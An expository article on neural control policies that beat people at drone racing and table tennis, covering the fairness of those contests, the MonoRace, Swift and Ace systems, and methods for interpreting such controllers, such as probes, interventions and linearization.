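# Superhuman neural policies for control and planning: how well they perform and how far people can understand them

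## What a policy is, and what it means to exceed people and to be understood

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. The agent may be a drone, a robot arm or a chess program. In the strongest systems of the past decade, the rule is a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds to many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Systems built around such networks have beaten people at Go, chess, the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 and the driving simulator Gran Turismo, and since 2023 some have beaten champion pilots in races between real drones. Nobody wrote down the rules these networks follow. An engineer can print every weight of a racing policy and still be unable to explain why the drone turned when it did. How well a policy performs against people is therefore a separate question from how far people can understand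 what it does.

### A cart that must stop at a mark

Picture a cart on a straight, level track with a mark painted on it. The cart has to come to rest on the mark. Its *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here two numbers: the position x, in metres from the mark (negative while the cart is still short of it), and the speed v. Its *action* is an acceleration u, forwards or backwards, which the policy sets afresh at every time step. One policy that does the job is

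u = −2x − 3v

When the cart is standing still half a metre short of the mark, it accelerates forwards at 1 m/s². If it is rolling forwards at 1 m/s at the same spot, the formula gives 1 − 3 = −2 m/s², so the cart brakes.

*Reinforcement learning* is for cases where nobody knows a good formula. The designer supplies only a *reward*, a number after each step, for instance −1 for every step in which the cart is not yet at rest on the mark. The learning program starts from an arbitrary policy, lets it drive many times, and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to be maximised as the expected value of the return

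G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from now onwards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. With the −1 reward and no discounting (γ = 1), a state from which the cart needs twelve more steps on average has the value −12. Many training methods learn this estimate alongside the policy, because a jump in value right after an action is evidence that the action helped, long before the cart arrives.

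Games need an opponent, and *self-play* provides one. *Beyond Games* (2023) defines it as having some version of the same policy control every player. For example, two carts racing for one mark could each run a copy of the policy, perhaps an older one, so the opponent improves as the policy learns. *Beyond Games* reserves the term *self-competition* for a lone cart trying to beat its own record.

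### Fast control and long-horizon planning

The cart is a small example of *fast control*, in which a policy makes many decisions a second, the physics is continuous, and feedback on each error comes quickly. If the cart brakes slightly too hard, the next sensor reading shows it and the next action corrects for it. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and Blaha, 2026) describes a full-sized example, a racing drone with a small network that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

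*Long-horizon planning* means choosing early moves that pay off or fail many steps later and often can't be undone. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that a game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, with some 300 options at each. A bad opening move may lose the game a hundred moves later. The well-known Go and chess systems add search, a program outside the network that explores possible continuations.

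Control and planning differ more in how late a mistake shows and whether later actions can repair it than in the number of steps. Murphy explains that setting the discount factor to γ = 1 − 1/T makes an agent look about T steps ahead, so with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. At 500 decisions a second, the same two seconds take a thousand steps and a γ of 0.999, but that is still not a long plan. The distinction is still somewhat blurred. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, found that their drone Swift took tighter turns than human champions. They hypothesise that its training optimised over a longer stretch of track, while people plan only for the next gate.

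People interpreting a fast controller mostly want to know which features of the situation drive its output, whereas people interpreting a planner want to know whether anything inside the network represents future moves at all.

### What counts as superhuman

A *superhuman* policy is better than the best people at the same task under stated conditions. A system that only matches experts is *expert-level*. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sony's robot Ace beat eight of nine professionals, one of them a former world number five, in the spring of 2026. This doesn't establish that Ace is superhuman, because it has yet to beat the very best active players under the same rules. Labels for the human players can also be imprecise. The "elite players" in Ace's earlier matches had more than ten years' experience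 and trained about 20 hours a week, according to heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*.

Most of the difficulty sits in the phrase "under stated conditions". Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a contest between person and machine can be unfair: what each side perceives, what actions each can take and how fast, how much each has practised, what compiled knowledge each may use (opening books, for example), computing power, emotion and fatigue, and general common sense. They conclude that only a system practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could satisfy all seven. They do not conclude that contests are worthless, and they add that a machine's unfair advantage in a game may be exactly what a real application needs. The sensible response is to report what a contest held equal and what it did not. Kaufmann and colleagues do this unusually well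 for Swift:

| Condition | Swift's races against people |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Both sides had onboard video, at 30 frames a second for Swift and 120 for the pilots. Swift also had an inertial sensor, while the pilots, sitting on the ground, felt no acceleration. |
| Reaction time | About 40 ms for Swift, and 220 ms on average for expert pilots |
| Hardware | Drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion |
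| Practice | One week on the track for the pilots; training in simulation for Swift, then tuning with data from the same track |
| Opponents | Three champions, 25 races in all |

The gap in reaction time matters because a drone at 100 km/h covers five metres in 180 ms. Sensors can matter even more. Earlier drones had reached expert speed using external motion-capture cameras that gave them their exact position, and Kaufmann and colleagues call the comparison with human pilots unfair. *On Your Own* (2025) shows the size of the effect within one project, whose drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with these cameras but was only "competitive" with a champion in an arena without them.

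In board games, eyesight and reflexes hardly matter, and disputes are instead about what each side knows. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov complained that nobody had shown him the machine's earlier games, whereas its openings had been prepared with him in mind. The number of opponents matters in every domain, because a few matches against champions are weak evidence of how a policy fares against someone who looks for its weaknesses. OpenAI's Dota 2 program defeated the world champion team in 2019 and then won 99.4% of its competitive games in four days of open play. Canaan and colleagues record that one human team still beat it ten times in a row.

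### What counts as understood

"Interpretable" has a less precise meaning than "superhuman". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers kept claiming interpretability without defining it, and asked them to define it before making the claim. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) still found no agreed definition for policies. The word is used in at least four senses, and a policy can be interpretable in one sense but not in the others.

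*Simulatability* is the strictest in form. Lipton asks whether a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps essentially the same definition. The cart formula meets it because it takes only two multiplications. Kohler and colleagues print a policy of similar size for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The policy computes a weighted sum of position and speed for each of three actions (pushing left, coasting and pushing right) and chooses the action with the largest sum. Trying a few numbers near the valley floor shows that, except at very low speed, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, which builds up its swing.

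Reading a whole policy is a different task from working out a single decision. A large decision tree, for example, has many branches, but any one decision follows only one of them. Kohler and colleagues therefore use program size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy, and computing time to estimate the effort of deriving one action. Judged by program size, a compact neural network may be easier to read than a huge tree, a possibility Lipton had already raised. Simulatability, meaning that a person can work through a policy's calculations by hand, does not guarantee insight. A network with 64 internal units that controls a cart needs 192 multiplications for each action. A patient person could do them in about an hour and get the right number without understanding why it is right.

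A *description of the parts* gives each component a meaning. Lipton calls this decomposability. In the cart formula, 2 sets how strongly the cart is pulled toward the mark, and 3 sets how strongly its speed is resisted. Such meanings can depend on the model's other inputs. In one of Lipton's examples, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk changes sign depending on whether age is also an input.

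A *description of the algorithm* states the procedure that the policy carries out. Two networks might stop the cart equally well, one by balancing distance against speed as the formula does, the other by estimating the stopping distance and braking once it equals the distance left. Labels for individual units need not settle which is which. (Lipton's own term "algorithmic transparency" refers to something else, namely whether people understand the *training* procedure well enough to prove, say, that it converges.)

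The last is a *correct account of why one action was chosen*. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that a "why" question asks why one thing happened instead of another, and that the answer should include only the factors that made the difference. For example, the cart braked half a metre before the mark instead of accelerating because it was rolling at 1 m/s, and the formula would have sped it up if it had been moving at less than a third of a metre per second. This fully explains the action at that moment, but not what the cart does on the rest of the track. The paper also warns that most methods available at the time produced explanations that were, at best, reliable locally and misleading globally.

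People can reach any of these kinds of understanding by building a policy that is readable from the start or by explaining an opaque one after training. The second practice, called *post-hoc* explanation, leaves the policy unchanged and so does not reduce its performance, but the explanation can be persuasive and false. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to play a game while a separate model learned to produce commentary like that of human players. The commentary could be plausible yet unrelated to how the first model picked its moves. *Distillation*, the training of a simple policy to imitate a complex one, can serve either purpose. The simple policy can replace the network as the controller, which makes the controller readable by construction. If the network stays in control and the simple policy is used only to explain it, the reliability of the explanation depends on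 *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the two agree.

### Looking inside a network

An *activation* is a number that a network computes on the way from input to output. The 64-unit cart network turns position and speed into 64 activations and combines them into one acceleration. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training, so researchers examine activations to find out what the network has computed about the current situation. Single activations often have no clear meaning, so researchers also study *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many activations.

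A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen concept from activations. For example, a researcher could record the 64 numbers and the true stopping distance over thousands of runs, fit a linear formula that predicts the distance from the numbers, and test it on new runs. If the predictions are accurate, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it. A probe may also succeed because the concept is already easy to predict from the inputs. Careful researchers therefore run the same probe on the raw inputs and on an untrained network, and count only the improvement over those results.

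An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher deliberately changes activations or weights and observes the behaviour. *Ablation* removes a component, typically by setting it to zero or to its average. *Patching* copies activations from one run into another. If copying values from a slow approach into a fast one makes the cart brake later, those values matter for braking. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. Interventions give causal evidence, which probes cannot, but a crude one can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal running. Almost any damage also makes a cart drive badly, so a result is most informative when the behaviour changes in a specific way that the researcher predicted.

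### Four tests for an explanation

An explanation can satisfy its author and still be useless, so it needs tests that it could fail. One test is whether it helps people predict behaviour in new cases. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a work on language models, judges an explanation by how well it helps an outsider predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the procedure described in *ConSim* (2025), a person, or a language model standing in for one, receives the explanation and some examples with the explained model's outputs, then guesses the outputs for unseen examples. The score is the share of correct guesses. Much of this literature calls that score "simulatability" too, although the test requires no calculation by hand. The score needs a baseline because some behaviour is easy to guess without an explanation. For example, anyone can guess that a cart far from its target will move towards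 it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make their guesses without using the explanation. It adds that the test measures how useful the explanation is to the guesser, not how faithful it is to the model's internals.

We can also test an explanation by checking whether people can use it to change the policy's behaviour as intended. If the explanation identifies the activations that carry the location of the mark, shifting them by the equivalent of half a metre should make the cart stop half a metre from the mark and otherwise drive as before. This test is harder to pass by luck than prediction is, because the explanation has to identify something the network uses.

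One test of an explanation is whether it reveals the policy's failures in advance. The cart formula has no term for slope, so on a gradient that pulls the cart back at 0.2 m/s², the cart will stop where 2 × distance equals 0.2, ten centimetres short of the mark. We can work this out without building the hill. An explanation that predicts the policy correctly in 95% of ordinary cases can still fail this test, because the other 5% may be the cases where the policy breaks down.

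*Does it teach people something they can use?* People learn from strong policies without any explanation, so this test counts only what an explanation teaches them beyond what they learn by watching. Backgammon players changed several standard opening moves after watching the program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s, and later computer analysis confirmed the change. Nature Asia reports that the former Olympic table-tennis player Kinjiro Nakamura said he had thought one of the robot Ace's shots was impossible, but that after seeing Ace play it, he believed people could too.

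## How neural controllers came to beat people at racing and table tennis

In 2016, the fastest drone in an early series of autonomous races reached 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace. Three years later, a drone from Delft University of Technology peaked at 9.2 m/s in a competition with a million-dollar prize, but human pilots were still faster on comparable tracks. Bahnam and colleagues trace this history in their paper on MonoRace, a Delft drone that reached 28.2 m/s, slightly over 100 km/h, in April 2025.

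Two earlier systems had already beaten champions. GT Sophy, which Sony AI described in *Nature* in 2022, outraced champion drivers in the simulator Gran Turismo. It trained in the same simulator in which it raced, so what it learned about the car still applied in races. A real drone can't train in an exact simulation of its flight, because its battery voltage drops, its propellers wear and the air behaves in ways that no model fully captures. Swift, a drone-racing system from the University of Zurich, was the first to beat champions despite this problem. It won 15 of its 25 races in 2022, and Kaufmann and colleagues published the results in *Nature* the next year.

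Swift relied on a stereo camera to track its motion and a model fitted with motion-capture data to correct the estimates. Its policy set total thrust and rates of rotation, as a pilot does with the sticks, and a conventional controller turned those commands into motor speeds. MonoRace uses a single camera and needs neither motion-capture data nor a conventional controller.

### MonoRace from camera to motor

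The 966-gram drone has two sources of information, a forward-facing camera that takes 90 pictures a second and an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. The software uses its latest estimate of the drone's position to predict where the next gates should appear in the picture, then cuts out that part. A first neural network, GateNet, marks the pixels that belong to a gate. An ordinary geometric program then fits straight lines to the marked edges and takes their crossings as the gate's corners. Since the software already has the size and position of every gate, it can use the corners to calculate where the camera was.

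That last step needs a map, because Bahnam and colleagues compute the drone's position from the gates' known coordinates. This contradicts Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, which reports that MonoRace flew without one. *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, a Czech robotics group that also competed, confirms that teams received track maps in advance.

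A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, merges these position fixes with the inertial readings to produce the *state estimate*, which gives the drone's position, speed and tilt. The filter caused several crashes at first, because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit and the false readings threw the estimate off. The software now compares each reading with a physical model of the drone and uses the model's prediction when the two differ too much. Engineers could find this fault because the quantities at this stage have plain meanings. They could lay the estimated gate positions over the recorded video and see them drift away from the gates in the picture.

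The policy takes over from there. Its inputs are the drone's position relative to the current gate, its velocity, tilt and rotation, the speeds of the four motors, and the position and heading of the following gate. It gets nothing about later gates, although a policy that has trained on a single track could in principle recognise where it is from the way two gates lie to each other. The numbers pass through three layers of 64 units each, and out come four motor commands, 500 times a second. Counting one weight for each connection gives

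24 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 4 = 9,984

Each unit and each output also adds a constant, which brings the policy's total to 10,180 adjustable numbers. (Bahnam and colleagues give 24 inputs, but the quantities they list add up to 20, which would make the total 9,924.) The policy runs on a 480 MHz microcontroller on the drone.

Ten thousand multiplications are few for a neural network but far too many for a person to follow. The person in the cart example needed an hour for 192, and at that pace, working out one set of motor commands would take 52 hours.

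### Training for speed and for survival

The policy trained without images, in a physics simulator that gave it a perfect state estimate and computed the drone's motion from equations for thrust, drag and motor lag. Guido de Croon, who supervises the Delft team, told Live Science that the stripped-down simulator "ran really fast" and that the policy needed something like millions of tries.

Those equations don't exactly match any real drone, so the team used *domain randomization*. The simulator drew new values for the physical parameters at the start of each attempt. Most could differ from their measured values by up to 40 or 50 per cent. To fly well under all these conditions, a policy has to respond to what the drone actually does. The real drone completed its fastest lap even though the measured forces at times differed from the nominal model by more than 30 per cent.

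The main reward is for progress. At each step k the policy earns

λ · min(dₖ₋₁ − dₖ, v_max · Δt)

where d is the distance to the centre of the current gate, Δt is the length of the step, λ is a weight, and v_max sets the speed above which further progress earns nothing extra. The designers could add a bonus for each gate passed and a fixed penalty for crashing. They also penalised crossing a gate off-centre, rotating fast, and letting the next gate drift more than 60 degrees from the camera's axis. The camera term is there because the policy trains on perfect estimates and so has no reason of its own to keep a gate in view. Another penalty, on abrupt changes in the motor commands, came later, after an early policy had flipped the motors between minimum and maximum until they overheated.

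These terms explain a little of the drone's behaviour. For example, it tends to keep the next gate in view because the designers penalised it for not doing so. But the terms don't explain how ten thousand numbers produce that behaviour, or what trade-offs it involves elsewhere.

During the competition the team trained a family of networks and named each after the whole seconds in its fastest real time for two laps, so M16's best time was between 16 and 17 seconds. The team trained the cautious networks and the fast ones with different settings. M23's training rewarded progress only up to 10 m/s, varied the drone's thrust by 50 per cent and counted a gate as passed only if the drone's centre came within 20 centimetres of the gate's centre, though the real openings were 1.5 metres wide. The team made M16 by retraining a copy of M17 with slightly wider practice gates and only 15 per cent variation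 in thrust.

M23 completed 38 of its 43 real flights, or 88.4 per cent, and M17 completed five of seven. In simulation, all the networks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. The simulator predicted real lap times well but real crashes poorly, because it left out the vision system's errors. Accelerometer saturation caused both of M17's crashes. Even someone who understood the policy perfectly would not have predicted them, because the policy was responding to a wrong estimate of the drone's position. These success rates are also not a formal guarantee, which would have to cover conditions that the team never flew in.

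### What happened in Abu Dhabi

The race took place on 11 and 12 April 2025 in an indoor hall, over two laps of eleven gates. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* puts it in November 2025. That can't be right, because ESA (2025), the European Space Agency, which had developed the type of network that Delft used, published an account of the victory that summer. After separate contests for drones and for people, the best of each met in a knockout tournament. Bahnam and colleagues print the organisers' times:

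| Round | Delft's drone | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | M17, 17.18 s | Vicent, no time |
| Semi-final | M16, 16.59 s | Killian, no time |
| Final | M16, no time | Yuki, no time |

The paper also gives the semi-final time as 16.56 seconds, measured by the drone's own clock. The best human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, set in a race between two pilots who had already lost. The gap of two and a half seconds over two laps is large, and it is the strongest evidence in MonoRace's favour.

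The head-to-head wins are weaker evidence than they sound. None of the three human opponents recorded a time against the drone, so it never had to beat a pilot who finished. In the final, the organisers recorded no time for either side, and Bahnam and colleagues count it as a win without explaining how the organisers decided it. Robin Ferede, a member of the team, told ESA that the drone "crossed the finish line first", which is hard to reconcile with a missing time. He also said the team had fine-tuned the network between runs, so the pilots did not all face the same fixed policy.

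Nine months later, in January 2026, a person won at the second season of the same championship. The South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, a team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four. tbreak's *Man vs Machine* notes that the autonomous drones again had one camera and one inertial sensor. TII's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event at 12.032 seconds, and Bernama reports that Delft's drone was second at 12.832 seconds. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Kim often let the drone take an early lead in the final, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. In the ninth heat it clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the difference was that Kim's drone had also fallen but he had been able to carry on. She added that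 unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by a nearby drone could both disrupt the sensors.

### Why trial and error beat optimal control

Before turning to reinforcement learning, the Delft team trained its networks to copy mathematically optimal flights. Ferede told ESA that these networks worked perfectly in simulation but crashed the real drone, no matter how much the team improved the model. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments that best explain why.

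In *optimal control*, an engineer writes down a model of the drone and a quantity to minimize, and a computer solves for the commands that make it smallest. Solving for a whole racetrack takes hours, so usually a planner works out the fastest possible flight beforehand, and a controller then keeps the drone as close to that plan as it can. Song and colleagues tested this method, which they call trajectory tracking, and contouring control, which follows a path in space but chooses its own timing. Their learned policy had no plan and instead received a reward for progress toward the next gate, much like MonoRace's. Each cell below gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

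| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the same simple physics that all three methods assumed | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulator with more realistic physics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest of the three when the model was right, but it won because it stayed in the air when the model was wrong. A time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust all the time, so a drone that falls behind has no spare thrust to catch up. The plan also sets a time for each position, so a drone that is a little late receives commands meant for a place it hasn't reached, and following them can take it into the edge of a gate.

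Is reinforcement learning simply better at optimising, or was it optimising something better? Song and colleagues tested the two possibilities separately. First they had a learned policy minimise the same tracking cost as the conventional controller. It tracked the plan *less* accurately, so it was not the better optimiser. Then they trained two policies with the same learning algorithm, one to track the plan and one to make progress through the gates. With the realistic physics, the tracking policy failed and the progress policy passed every gate. Neither had trained with randomized physics, so randomization can't explain the difference between them. (It may well explain part of the results in the table, where the learned policy could benefit from it and the other methods could not.)

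Song and colleagues conclude that the objective matters, not the optimiser. But classic optimal control can't handle the progress objective, so being able to use that objective is an advantage of the learning method. Optimal control can also trade speed for safety. In earlier work, a real drone tracked a trajectory at 6.12 seconds a lap without crashing, because the plan assumed less thrust than the drone had.

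The gain came with a loss of readability. Engineers can draw a planned trajectory, check it against the gates and compare it with the flight afterwards. Song and colleagues say that control engineers favour splitting the task into planning and tracking largely because they can interpret what each part produces. The learned policy flew better because it didn't have to follow an intermediate plan. Its designers can still map its value function over the track to see which positions are promising, but the map doesn't lay out a route. Song and colleagues compared only two conventional methods, so their results don't prove that every strong controller must give up a readable plan.

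In June 2022 the same group raced a learned policy against three champions, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, in solo time trials. The policy, which had trained for ten minutes on a workstation, set the best lap times, and its laps varied much less than the pilots'. It flew a shorter path and passed closer to the gate edges. Song and colleagues attribute these tight margins partly to the near-perfect position data the policy received from motion-capture cameras. The policy also had a shorter delay than any pilot.

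### Racing in company

A time trial doesn't test how a policy copes with other racers. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) simulated a race between four copies of a policy that had trained alone. The copies had an 85 per cent probability of colliding at the first gate, because identical policies that can't perceive one another choose the same line. MonoRace had the same weakness. In Abu Dhabi's four-drone race, it flew into another team's drone while lapping it and came third. This weakness can be predicted without looking inside either network, because their inputs contain nothing about other drones.

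Drones whose policies were trained together learned to take complementary lines and almost never touched, but they had adapted to their particular partners. When Geles and colleagues raced one of these policies against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race. To address this, the Zurich group used *league play*, in which a policy trains against a changing pool of opponents: its own earlier versions, policies trained alone, and policies trained jointly. The resulting policy completed roughly 90 per cent of the race distance against three copies of itself, and 56 per cent in fields of eight. In mixed simulated races its average lap took 4.96 seconds, against 4.93 for the policies trained alone. Those policies were reckless but still took the most first places, so the league-trained policy's caution is an advantage only if the scoring rewards finishing.

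The group then raced the league policy against Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion, on identical 220-gram drones. When each flew alone, the policy's best time for three laps was 16.065 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.109, a gap of 1.044 seconds. His slow start doesn't fully explain that gap, although their best first laps, 5.540 and 6.627 seconds, differed by slightly more. When he raced against one drone, he cut his best first lap to 6.056 seconds, but his best three-lap time was 17.087, hardly faster than before.

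He completed every solo run. Against one drone he covered an average of 53 per cent of the race before crashing, while the policy covered 100 per cent. Against three drones he covered 58 per cent and the policy 92 per cent. Geles and colleagues attribute this to the risks he took to catch up. Turbulence may have contributed too; Kim complained of "dirty air" from the drone ahead of him in Abu Dhabi. The samples are small, with five races against one drone and four against three, all with the same human pilot. The policy also received the exact position and velocity of every drone from the motion-capture system, including drones behind it, which a pilot looking through a forward camera can't see.

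### Ace at the table

Table tennis adds an opponent who is trying to make each shot hard to return. Sony's robot Ace tracks the ball with a network of cameras and plays with an eight-jointed arm. In its first formal matches, in April 2025, Ace won three of five against elite players and lost both against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes a second series, against eight professionals, from February to April 2026. The table orders the results by the players' best world ranking, with men and women ranked separately.

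| Opponent | Best ranking | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 100% | No |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 0% | No |

Shiomi played on two days, which probably explains why Mukai and colleagues report eight wins against nine professionals. Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight different professionals it played.

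Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, thought that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The results fit her estimate for women well, but her estimate for men looks generous, because Ace won most of its matches against only one of the four men, none of whom has ever ranked above 99th. She expected men with better serves or more power to break through its defence. She also said that she could not read its intentions or exploit nervousness as she would with a person. Every opponent was meeting Ace for the first time, except Shiomi on her second day. Regular opponents might find other weaknesses, although Shiomi did no better when she returned three weeks later.

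Sony changed many parts of the system between the two series. The policy doubled in size to about 4.5 million weights, some 450 times as many as MonoRace's. The *critic*, a second network that learns the value function during training, grew eightfold to about 51.5 million. The team added professional players' shots to the training data and a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive. They also cut ball detection time from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds, made the robot's base more than four kilograms lighter and fitted stronger motors to two joints. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much the larger network contributed.

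Ace became slightly easier to follow in 2026, when a single network replaced the bank of different networks it had used for variety in 2025. An extra input specifies which of nine skills the network should use. Each skill combines a direction (left, middle or right) with backspin, topspin or no added spin, so an engineer can look up which kind of shot the system selected. But the system samples these skills to keep its play unpredictable, so the label doesn't give a tactical reason for the shot. Nor does it explain how 4.5 million weights turn the selected skill into a movement of the arm.

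### Which of them are superhuman

In most of these cases the verdict depends on the conditions of the contest.

| System | Judgement | Main inequality in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | Superhuman in its simulator | It trained in an exact copy of the race world |
| Song and colleagues' policy | Superhuman in solo laps with motion capture | Position data and delay |
| Swift | Narrowly ahead of three champions on one track | Delay |
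| Zurich's league policy | Faster than one national champion, with motion capture | Position data, including that of rivals |
| MonoRace | Superhuman pace on one weekend, expert-level as a racer | Direct control of the motors |
| Ace | Expert-level | Several cameras around the play, and novelty to its opponents |

Sensing is the best supported of the three kinds of advantage, because the drone in *On Your Own* outperformed professionals only where it had motion capture. But exact position data can't be necessary for speed, since MonoRace used a single camera and was two and a half seconds faster than any pilot in its tournament. In January 2026, its successors couldn't recover when something went wrong, and in many cases bad sensor data was the cause.

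The effect of reaction time is harder to estimate. Swift reacted several times faster than its opponents, and MonoRace can change a motor command from zero to full in two milliseconds, although the motor takes longer to respond. A race in which the policy had to wait as long as a person does would measure this advantage directly. Until someone holds such a race, it's unclear how much of the policies' success comes from better decisions and how much from faster reactions.

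Hardware matters least in the Zurich drone races, where both sides flew identical drones, and most in table tennis, where it both helps and hinders Ace. Ace's arm reaches the ball quickly and doesn't tire, but the professionals put far more spin on the ball than Ace could. Sony AI names spin as the next thing to improve.

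## How researchers interpret fast control policies

One control problem has a solution that anyone can read, which makes it a useful standard for judging the others. A mass slides without friction along a straight line, at position x and speed v. Its acceleration u can take any value between −1 and 1, and it has to come to rest at the origin in the shortest possible time. The best policy never accelerates gently. It pushes at full strength one way and then at full strength the other way, which engineers call *bang-bang control*:

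u = −sign(x + v|v|/2)

The sign function turns any positive number into 1 and any negative number into −1. A mass that brakes at full strength travels v²/2 before it stops, so the sum in the brackets is the place where the mass would come to rest if it started braking now. At x = 2 and v = −1, that place is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The mass would stop well short of the origin, so it should keep accelerating toward it, with u = −1. At x = 2 and v = −2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so the mass has to start braking at once to stop exactly on the origin. (The sign of zero is zero, so the complete law needs an extra line: when the sum is zero, brake at full strength.)

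The sum is zero along a curve in the plane of position and velocity, called the *switching curve*. Starting from x = 2 and v = −1, the mass accelerates for 0.58 seconds, reaches the curve at x = 1.25 and then brakes for 1.58 seconds.

This law passes all four tests of an explanation set out earlier. It predicts the action in every state. People can use it to change the behaviour, since replacing x with x − 0.5 moves the stopping place by half a metre. They can also use it to find failures in advance. For example, if the brakes deliver 0.8 instead of 1, a mass at x = 2 and v = −2 needs 2.5 metres to stop and overshoots by half a metre. Finally, any driver can learn from it to brake when the stopping distance equals the distance left.

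Researchers can train a network on the same problem and compare it with the law. *An Actor Critic Method for Free Terminal Time Optimal Control* (2022) colours the plane of position and speed by the network's output and draws the switching curve on top. The output changes steeply but smoothly from −1 to +1 near the curve, because the network computes a continuous function. The smooth change also prevents chattering, in which a bang-bang controller flips rapidly between its two extremes. The same work compares the learned value function with the true one. Wherever the best first move is u = −1, the shortest possible time to the origin is

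T = v + 2√(x + v²/2)

which gives 2.16 seconds for x = 2 and v = −1. *Solving Functional Optimization with Deep Networks and Variational Principles* (2024) starts the mass at rest at x = 1, where the exact solution switches after one second and arrives after two. The network learned the correct arrival time and differed slightly from the exact control at the switch. In *Time-optimal neural feedback control of nilpotent systems as a binary classification problem* (2025), the network only has to choose between the two extremes, and the comparison is between its arrival time and the exact minimum.

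There is no such formula for a racing drone. Drag changes the stopping distance, so v²/2 is no longer right. Motors take time to respond, so the controller has to switch early, and the state must include the current motor speeds as well as position and speed. The drone must also pass through gates at angles that suit whatever comes next. Engineers can still write down longer laws for some of these complications when the motion is along a straight line, but for a drone they compute the answers numerically. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, did this for a simulated quadcopter that was subject to drag and moved only sideways and up and down. They solved for the most economical flight from each of 200,000 random starting states and trained networks on 11.8 million examples from those flights. They could check how closely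 each network copied the examples, but they had no switching curve to look for inside it.

### Reading a network's gains

The coefficients in the cart formula u = −2x − 3v are its *gains*, which set how strongly the action responds to each input. A neural network has no fixed gains, but near any one state a smooth network behaves almost like such a formula. *Linearization* finds that local formula. The engineer chooses a state, usually one where the machine should stay put, and computes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. These numbers form a table called the *Jacobian*. The engineer then combines it with the equations of motion to work out whether small disturbances grow or die away.

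For the cart, a small disturbance splits into two parts that shrink as e⁻ᵗ and e⁻²ᵗ, and the slower part falls to a tenth of its size in 2.3 seconds. The same analysis shows that the controller can tolerate a delay of about 0.44 seconds in the position and speed readings. With a longer delay, the cart's swings around the mark grow instead of shrinking, because the controller is responding to where the cart used to be.

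Izzo and colleagues linearized 27 networks, with one to nine hidden layers, at hover. All 27 were stable there, and the slowest disturbance took between 0.59 and 2.54 seconds to fall to a tenth of its initial size. Networks with one hidden layer copied the optimal flights with roughly three to five times the error of the deeper ones, but they tolerated delays of 134 to 140 milliseconds. The deeper networks became unstable at delays of between 22 and 91 milliseconds. An engineer who compared only the copying errors would probably have chosen a network that is more likely to fail on a drone with slow electronics.

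So linearization passes the prediction test and the test of revealing failures in advance, but only close to the chosen state. *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019) shows how quickly it can mislead further away. For one network the calculated delay limit was 63.8 milliseconds, but in simulated manoeuvres with delays of only 18 and 36 milliseconds, the controller became increasingly unstable, until it could neither follow the optimal path nor hover at the end of it. The calculated limit applied mostly to hovering rather than to such manoeuvres.

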